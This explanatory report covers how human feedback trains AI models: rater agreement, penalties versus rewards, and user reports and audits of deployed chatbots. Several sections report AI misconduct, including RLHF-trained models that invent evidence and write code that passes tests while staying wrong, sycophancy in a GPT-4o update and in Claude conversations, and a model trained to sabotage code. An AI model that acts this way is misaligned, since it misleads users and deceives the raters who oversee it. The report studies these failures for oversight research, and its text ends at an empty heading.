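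That figure combines the two tasks, but *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and AI answers, reports them separately. Its crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. When they ranked answers to the same question, they agreed 62.39% of the time on which was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless.

These raw agreement rates include agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. About 55% of the answers were labeled "unsafe", so chance would produce about 51% agreement on safety, and kappa would be about 0.63. For a choice between two answers, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is roughly 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether an answer was harmful. They agreed much less on which of two answers was more harmful, and almost as little on which was more helpful. Ranking also forces raters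 to choose when two answers are equally harmless.

Later datasets are harder to compare because they differ in what people labelled and how. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 prompt-answer pairs. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) covers borderline prompts that an automatic safety filter had misjudged, and *HarmThoughts* (2026) covers single sentences from AI models' written reasoning. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people checked each item against a written rule. For *SHARD* (2026), three people per item chose the more helpful of two answers. Fleiss' kappa, in the table, extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

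| Dataset | What people judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails* | Whether an answer is safe | Raw agreement | 82% |
| *BeaverTails* | Which answer is more harmless | Raw agreement | 61% |
| *BeaverTails* | Which answer is more helpful | Raw agreement | 62% |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Whether an answer is harmful | Cohen's kappa | 0.66 |
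| *Paved with True Intents* | Whether a borderline prompt is harmful | Kappa | 0.55 |
| *HarmThoughts* | What kind of behaviour a sentence shows | Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 and 0.80 (two groups) |
| *BabelSafe* | Whether an answer breaks a rule | Match with the dataset's own label | 73% |
| *SHARD* | Which answer is more helpful | Kappa | 0.48 |

The kappas for harm are all higher than the one for helpfulness, which does not support the idea that raters find harm harder to judge. But the items, the raters and the number of options differ too much for a stronger conclusion.

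The two people who labelled the 1,050 pairs agreed on 92.57% of them. One marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103, which means they had 93 in common. The first person confirmed 90% of the second's harmful labels, but the second confirmed only 58% of the first's. They seem to have had similar ideas of harm but different thresholds. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.851, using a version that sets chance agreement at 50%. That version is less sensitive to how rare harmful labels are, but readers can easily overlook how many of those labels only one person applied.

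### Errors that look right

In 2022, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues noticed that the workers still often preferred answers containing broken web links, though clicking a link once would have shown that it didn't work.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approve wrong answers, and whether training on human feedback makes the errors harder to spot. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

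The researchers compared each model before and after training. For the reading task, they used reward models that had learned from human judgments, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests, because this was similar to how the students checked code.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | After | All mistaken verdicts, before training | After |
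|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers hardly became more correct. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass all of a student's three to five tests and still be wrong, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the missed errors.

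Before training, the evaluators weren't clearly worse at catching wrong answers than at accepting right ones. In the first and third rows, they approved wrong answers slightly less often than they made mistakes overall. After training, their approval rate for wrong answers was higher than their overall error rate in every row. This comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. But it suggests that training can create the asymmetry by removing errors that raters catch and leaving the ones they miss.

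The time limit mattered too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The results therefore come from hurried checking and from small models that are now several generations old.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

An error can annoy users, but they may enjoy flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

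The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the good results, and it chose to launch. After two days of wider use and user feedback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

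OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If both are true, the negative ratings had good precision but poor recall, so a lack of them didn't show that the model was fine. OpenAI gives no figures for how many people gave flattering answers a thumbs-down.

Later research suggests why people might not object. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same AI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

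In separate tests, the researchers put each version under repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. But participants rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction score averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The most flattering version didn't score significantly below the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust.

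People discussing a four-day week have little chance to catch a factual error, so the ratings don't show that they knowingly prefer false answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked being contradicted or how the model did it. A politer version might have narrowed the gap.

Flattery can also make people worse at judging it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. Brief conversations with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict, so they would have little reason to give its answers a thumbs-down.

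Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in about 9.5% of the online ChatGPT discussions it covers. Other users defended the validation, and one credited it with improving somebody's mental health. Because people disagree about whether flattery is a fault, they won't penalize it consistently.

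Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or script the user's personal decisions. In feedback data, users gave thumbs-ups at above-average rates to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in the main sample, so a developer could easily miss them in overall satisfaction figures.

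### Complaints in chat logs

Users complain more readily when an answer fails them immediately, and developers can find these complaints in stored conversations. Liu and colleagues tested whether the complaints make good training data, using conversations from two public collections. In LMSYS, people mostly compare chatbots, and in WildChat, they use one for everyday tasks.

The simplest method encourages answers that drew praise and discourages those that drew complaints. It improved one small model, Mistral, on both tests. But another, Vicuna, barely changed on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and got worse on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

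Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites.

| Small model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, rewrite from scratch | MT-Bench, rewrite using the complaint | WildBench, rewrite from scratch | WildBench, rewrite using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
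| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. The researchers suggest that complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which is unhelpful when a request already states what the user wants.

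Some of the noise came from the AI model that found the complaints. When the researchers checked its work against their own labels for whole conversations, only 61.1% of the messages it had marked as feedback were feedback, and it had found 35.9% of all the feedback. The poor training results therefore don't prove that the users' complaints were wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues go further and blame the AI judges that score the results. In their experiments with real complaints, a large model resolved 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A small model resolved 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. In the cases where only the answer written with the complaint solved the problem, an AI judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

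The resolution rates for real complaints are unreliable because human checks agreed poorly with the AI scoring. But the results were similar for the planted faults, where the scoring was much more reliable. The large model fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without. When it fixed a fault only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of cases. A user's complaint can evidently contain information that an AI judge misses.

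### Do separate labels and written rules help?

Asking raters about harm separately from helpfulness keeps them from overlooking a danger because the answer is useful. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to recognize either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. If a developer asks only which answer is more helpful, raters may therefore reward the one that gives better instructions for a crime.

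In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) compared separate labels with a single overall preference. They trained three small models each way and measured how often the trained version beat the original.

| Model | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate labels | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
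| Alpaca2 | 88.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca3 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Separate labels produced better results throughout, although the gain in harmlessness was negligible for Alpaca1. The two approaches also used different training methods, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

Written rules seem to help as well, though none of these studies compared the same raters on the same items with and without rules. The annotators for *HarmThoughts* used written definitions and reached the highest kappas in the first table. They had also passed a screening test that a third of the candidates failed, so selection could explain part of their agreement.

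Rules don't remove mistakes that raters share. Individual raters for *BabelSafe* matched the dataset's label on 72.6% of answers, and majorities of ten raters matched it on 82.7%. If the ten had erred independently, their majority would have matched about 89% of the time. So some answers probably misled most of the ten. Others may have been mislabeled, since an AI model produced the labels.

Raters who often disagree can still be useful. The people who labelled borderline prompts for *Paved with True Intents* agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55), but replacing a dataset's original labels with theirs raised a safety filter's score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding their descriptions of what the user was trying to do raised it to 0.822.

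### Can AI critics find what people miss?

An AI critic could point out a suspicious line in a program, so the rater can check that line instead of every line. This could help raters find hidden faults, which separate labels and rules do little to expose. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

AI judges may be least reliable where people most need their help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested an AI judge on pairs of answers, only one of which had corrected a planted fault. The judge chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback to fix it.

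AI judges also raise false alarms. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people each checked an AI judge's labels on 152 answers, half labelled "unsafe" and half "safe". They disagreed with the judge in 27 of their 228 verdicts on the "unsafe" answers and 4 of their 228 on the "safe" ones, so the judge was stricter than they were. One person rejected 15 "unsafe" labels and another only 5, so it is hard to say how many were false alarms.

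If the human verdicts are right, the judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe answers in that balanced sample. At the same rate, if 20 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would wrongly flag about 105 of the 980 safe ones. Raters who had to check every flag might start to ignore the judge, or might trust it too much and reject good answers.

One detector that examines a model's internal activity was almost perfect at finding faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models, whose misleading errors had arisen in ordinary training, and it did little better than guessing.

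### Rating the outcome later

Some hidden faults become visible if the rater waits. A traveller can judge a chatbot's visa advice much better at the border than when first reading it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it didn't report any results from doing so.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they also trained models on whether their answers were correct. The models gave more correct answers, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. But programs and exam questions have known right answers, unlike most personal advice.

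Rating an answer later also helps only if people realize that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. A later rating would probably catch these cases. In about 50 others, users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that Claude had validated, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these users still held the beliefs, and one thanked Claude for "saving the day".

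## How AI training uses penalties and rewards

Raters miss some faults in AI answers, but suppose for now that every label is right. A developer can penalize bad answers, reward good ones, or do both. Unlike a reward, which identifies an answer worth repeating, a penalty identifies an answer to avoid without specifying what should replace it.

### One update on three answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, A, B and C, and gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only B is right. The model has a score z for each answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each answer's e^z by the sum of e^z for all three.

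REINFORCE, a standard training method, samples one answer and then changes every score:

change in score = step size × reward × (1 if this answer was the sampled one, otherwise 0, minus its probability)

With a step size of 1 and a reward of −1 for A, A's score changes by −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4, B's by +0.3 and C's by +0.1. The table gives the probabilities after this update and after two alternatives.

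| Update | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Penalize A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Reward B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Penalize C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Suppose a model favours A, a wrong answer, over B, the right one, and hasn't yet tried C, another wrong answer. Penalizing A makes B more likely, but it also makes C more likely. Rewarding B makes both wrong answers less likely. Penalizing C shifts most of its lost probability to A and makes B less likely.

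A penalty therefore works best when the model's next most likely answer is a good one. If C were right and B wrong, penalizing A would raise C's probability only from 0.10 to 0.12, but B's from 0.30 to 0.44. Rewards have a different weakness because the model has to produce a right answer before anyone can reward it, and it would produce C only once in ten tries.

### Separate weights for good and bad answers

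Around 2023 and 2024, several new methods let developers train on labelled answers without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used single answers that people had marked desirable or undesirable, and gave the two kinds separate weights, λ_D and λ_U. Training tries to reduce this loss:

- for a desirable answer, λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- for an undesirable answer, λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

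Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training, and z₀ is a reference point based on how much training has changed the model overall. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly that value levels off.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable answers, the weight on each undesirable answer (λ_U) would be 1 and the weight on each desirable answer (λ_D) would be between 10 and 15. They suspect that giving good answers slightly more total weight helps because most benchmarks reward good output more than they punish bad output. To prevent toxic language, they suggest giving bad answers more weight instead. The balance can greatly affect performance. In one test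 with equal numbers of both kinds and λ_U fixed at 1, halving λ_D from 1 to 0.5 lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while doubling it to 2 lowered the score to 45.3.

### When the preferred answer loses

Direct preference optimization (DPO), another method from this period, trains on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other. Its loss is −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, so it depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and that of the rejected answer falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 8, so the loss falls even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often. The combined probability of all other answers, which nobody has rated, rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

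Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that these other answers can mean the opposite of the preferred one. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

This happens because the two answers are similar. The update pushes the model along the difference between its internal representations of them. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the shared part largely cancels, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

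This also happened in safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose answers were most alike, as measured inside the model, prevented the drop and worked better than the usual remedy, adding a reward for imitating the preferred answer.

A later method, which Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, needs no paired examples and can learn from positive or negative feedback alone. For mathematics and programming, many developers now replace human ratings with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), this approach underlies most open reasoning models.

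### Penalties alone in mathematics

Automatic checking made it easy to test penalties and rewards separately. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The models wrote eight answers to each problem. One version of the training used only penalties for wrong answers, and another used only rewards for right ones. GRPO, a common method, used both. A weighted version also used both, but scored right answers +0.1 and wrong ones −1.

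The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. "One try" is the chance that a single answer is right, and "256 tries" is the share of problems with at least one right answer among 256.

| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, one try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
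| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Weighted | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

A model trained with penalties alone nearly matched one trained with GRPO on the first try and did better over many tries. Training with rewards alone made the model repeat a narrow set of solutions, so it solved fewer problems in 256 tries than it had before training. The differences on AIME over 256 tries are small, though, and the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

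The first row makes the result much less surprising. Before this training, the model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems if it had enough tries. The right answer was usually among its likely alternatives, like B in the example, so removing wrong answers was enough. The other model, Qwen3-4B, had already scored 94.5% on MATH with its reasoning mode on. The researchers switched that mode off, and penalties alone brought the model to 94.0%. Penalties seem to have uncovered an ability that was already there.

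Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone, but not with the weighted version. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, penalties alone improved the model, though less than penalties and rewards together. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, penalties alone and rewards alone each did harm. On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone eventually produced garbled text, because they kept moving probability to words the model hadn't tried. Rewards alone taught that model to guess the answer without working it out.

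The best setting Tang and colleagues found gave rewards half the weight of penalties, while Zhu's weighted version gave them a tenth. Both results support giving penalties more weight than rewards, but not dropping rewards.

Rewards without penalties have also given poor results outside mathematics. *GEM* (2025), which describes a set of practice environments for AI agents, reports that scoring successes 1 and failures 0 worked poorly in some of its tasks, and suggests that the lack of penalties was the cause. Scoring failures −1 instead had mixed results. It didn't improve tool use in a mathematics task, and it led to overuse of tools in a question-answering task.

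### Why old samples favour rewards

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, also mainly on MATH. But the training answers came from an older copy of the model, which the researchers replaced only every 250 steps. Developers often reuse older answers because generating and checking new ones is slow.

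Their method subtracts a baseline from each reward. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with rewards of +1 for right and −1 for wrong. If the baseline is the average reward, −0.5, subtracting it leaves +1.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one, so the rewards and penalties both total 3. If the baseline is 0.1 lower, the values become +1.6 and −0.4, so the rewards total 3.2 and the penalties 2.4.

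All seven runs of Llama 8B with the average as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, which shifts the emphasis slightly towards rewards, kept training stable. Lowering it much further slowed learning, so Arnal and colleagues don't recommend ignoring failures.

The three-answer example suggests why. Suppose the older copy often gave C, while the current model gives it only 10% of the time. The training data from the older copy will then contain many penalties for C. Three in a row would change the current model's probabilities to 0.89 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.001 for C. The wrong answer, A, would crowd out the right answer, B, even though C had almost disappeared after the second penalty. With fresh samples, the model would soon stop producing C, so the penalties would stop too.

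The age of the samples probably explains at least part of the conflict, because Zhu's models learned from their own recent mistakes, while Arnal's learned from older ones they might no longer make. The kind of task can't explain it, since both teams used mathematical problems with checkable answers.

The lower baseline may also work by keeping the new model close to the older one, which has little to do with praise. Adding 0.1 to the value of every answer gives even wrong answers a small reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret this as imitation of the older model. If they are right, Arnal's result reflects the benefit of limiting how far the model changes as much as the value of positive feedback.

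*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared Arnal's method with GRPO on old samples. Arnal's method averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4, but Arnal's method did worse on three of the tests, all of which were competition tests.

### Changing the balance during training

Experiments on programming suggest that the best balance of penalties and rewards changes as a model learns. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. The smaller model's internal representations of correct programs were much more alike than those of failed ones. Alves and his colleagues found a similar pattern for positive and negative words.

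Rewarding similar programs concentrates the model on a few solutions. Failed programs differ so much that the corrections for them mostly cancel out, leaving only a correction for what the failures have in common. In this experiment, that correction roughly taught the model to write less text that wasn't code. When training emphasised penalties, the model therefore improved quickly, then stalled, and its output became less varied. In Tang's mathematics experiments, heavier penalties slowed progress from the start, so the early advantage may depend on the task or the model.

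Decugis and colleagues start with equal weights on rewards and penalties, then increase the penalties once the model's answers become less varied. Their method also changes how much hard problems count. On the smaller model, it reached its best single-try score 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting did, and on the larger model, 2,000 steps sooner.

The choice of bad examples also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research in which models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This seems to conflict with Razin's finding that similar pairs can backfire, but a near miss can look plausible to a reader without being close to the right answer in the model's internal representations.

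### Is a penalty like a prohibition?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes the strongest general case for penalties. It argues that people's preferences are open-ended and depend on context, whereas errors, such as a false fact or instructions for making malware, are separate and checkable. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of allowed answers and never readmits any that an earlier one ruled out. With enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

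A training update doesn't work like a rule in a list, because a later update can partly undo it. In the example, penalizing A lowers it from 0.60 to 0.44, but if the next penalty falls on C, A rises to 0.48. Cheng offers no new experiments and relies partly on Zhu's results, which come from problems where a program can reliably identify errors. The argument is more convincing for malware than for flattery, where people disagree about what counts as a fault.

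### What mistaken human penalties would change

Suppose a share f₁ of bad answers wrongly gets a reward, and a share f₂ of good answers wrongly gets a penalty. If the errors are random, they multiply the average training signal by J = 1 − f₁ − f₂. With f₁ = 10% and f₂ = 30%, J is 0.6, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns the opposite of what the developer wants.

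The formula treats both errors alike, but Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which false rewards did slightly more damage. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false penalties and 14.6 when most were false rewards, compared with 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports some results that lean this way, but says they don't establish a general preference.

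Random errors matter more when harm is rare. If chatbot users were as accurate as the readers in the experiment by Enock and colleagues, who flagged 47.1% of abusive comments and 1.3% of mild ones, and every answer without a flag counted as good, J (the difference between those two rates) would be 0.46. Even then, most penalties would be mistaken if few answers were harmful. On average, the feedback would still favor good answers over harmful ones, but the developer would need a great deal of it to detect the difference.

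Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because the model can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Human mistakes often follow patterns too. If users regularly give correct refusals a thumbs-down, the model can learn to stop refusing, and if they seldom penalize flattery, it can learn to flatter.

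Giving penalties more weight because they are scarce can magnify these mistakes. With 1,000 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs, the KTO rule would give each thumbs-down 13 to 20 times the weight of a thumbs-up. If 15 of the 50 thumbs-downs were mistaken, they would count as much as 200 to 300 thumbs-ups.

KTO has some protection against bad labels, because a label has little effect when it strongly contradicts what the model has learned. At β(r − z₀) = 6, a thumbs-down has only about 1% of the effect on the answer's probability that it would have at 0. But this would also weaken the effect of a correct thumbs-down on a harmful answer that earlier training had strongly encouraged.

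## How users and crowds can report faults in deployed AI

Developers can also use complaints after release to find and correct faulty answers, without turning every complaint into a training penalty. X has run a public version of this since February 2026.

### Crowds that edit an AI's notes

Some Community Notes on X now begin as AI drafts. When an experienced note writer flags a post as misleading, X's model Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every such note up to 5 May 2026, with 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

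The final versions of notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved the most. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because X is more likely to replace a note after a low score, and an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note. Almost half contained neither a link nor anything else a reader could check. Grok adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources but only 1% of the suggestions expressing a value judgment.

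The suggestions Grok adopted most readily did not always help most. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion. Those that adopted a challenge to a claim gained about 0.085 points more in helpfulness, on a scale where a note usually needs 0.40 to appear. Suggested wording edits and comments on whether a note was needed had similar effects. Criticisms of sources had no significant effect, although a sample of 285 could easily miss a modest one. Suggestions from people with extreme political viewpoints were associated with smaller gains.

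Despite these improvements, few of the notes ever appeared:

| Who wrote the note | Rated helpful | Average number of raters | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with revisions suggested by people | 1.8% | 25.7 | 5 |
| AI alone | 14.1% | 33.1 | 12 |
| People alone | 9.0% | 75.6 | 23 |

X needs five ratings before it can score a note, but at least half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all their versions. Ratings also don't carry over to new versions, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

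The 1.8% figure may exaggerate the gap, because a post with three versions can count as several failures. But even if every helpful version was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts got one. The posts may also have been harder to write about, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

AI accounts can also write notes on their own, which people then rate as usual. R Street, a US think tank, evaluated 31,464 notes from 24 such accounts. About a fifth of the notes received a verdict, but 88.8% of those verdicts were "Helpful", compared with 68.5% for notes by people. The comparison slightly favours the AI accounts because they can only write notes that call a post misleading. About 18% of the notes by people defended the post, and those may be harder to get approved.

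When raters rejected an AI note, they most often said that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their "Not Helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. A fact-checking program would have passed that note, so raters caught a fault that automatic checks tend to miss. But R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on ratings that called an AI note unnecessary.

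R Street also projects that 7,040 neglected AI notes would yield 6,193 more published corrections if enough people rated them. The projection assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that received a verdict, which is doubtful if raters skip notes that look pointless.

### What reports and audits can find

Dozens of people can judge the same note on X, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. If that person doesn't report a fault, the developer has to find it some other way.

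Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Users report 2% of the harmful answers and 0.01% of the rest, so the developer receives 20 correct reports and about 100 wrong ones. The developer could also audit 2,000 answers, chosen either at random or with the help of a classifier, a program that scores every answer for risk. If the 10,000 answers with the highest risk scores include half of the harmful ones, auditing 2,000 of those 10,000 would find about 100 harmful answers.

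| Channel | Answers checked | Harmful answers found | Checks per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 120 | 20 | 6 |
| Random audit | 2,000 | about 2 | 1,000 |
| Audit of the classifier's riskiest 1% | 2,000 | about 100 | 20 |

User reports are by far the cheapest way to find a harmful answer, and they can reveal kinds of harm that nobody designed the classifier to detect. But they miss 98% of the harm here, and they can't be used to measure total harm. If correct reports rise from 20 to 40 a day, harm may have doubled, or the company may have moved the report button somewhere easier to find.

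Only the random audit can estimate the total number of harmful answers without assumptions about users or the classifier. One day's audit is very imprecise, since finding two harmful answers is compatible with a true total from about 120 to 3,600 a day. After 30 days the developer would have checked 60,000 answers and found about 60 harmful ones, which narrows the range to roughly 760 to 1,290 a day. The audit could still miss a rare but catastrophic fault.

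The classifier audit gives a good estimate of the harm in the riskiest 1% of answers, but it doesn't cover the other 990,000, which include 500 harmful answers. Checking another 2,000 answers at random from those 990,000 would find about one harmful answer, so the developer can't easily confirm that the classifier captures half of the harm.

User reports and the classifier audit are more useful together, because the developer can compare them to estimate how often users report harm. In a month, the audit would find about 3,000 harmful answers. If users had reported 60 of them, the developer could estimate that users report 2% of the harm that the classifier can detect. Users probably report other harm less often, because obvious faults are easier for both people and classifiers to spot.

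Hospitals have a similar problem. For its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems contained patient harms that its own earlier study had identified. The systems had missed 49% of them, down from 86% in a 2012 report, according to TechTarget. One reason is that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Hospital staff are trained professionals, so chatbot users probably overlook much more.

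Ratings of Claude suggest that users overlook the harm of adopting false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of thumbs-ups was much lower than average in conversations where users regretted acting on Claude's advice, but higher than average in those where users adopted false beliefs.

A second AI model could alert users to faults they don't notice. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that sends each new chatbot answer and some of the earlier conversation to another model, which checks the answer for 14 kinds of harm. Such alerts might raise the 2% reporting rate, but users would have to share private conversations with a second system, and false alarms could lead to more mistaken reports.

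### What a report form should ask

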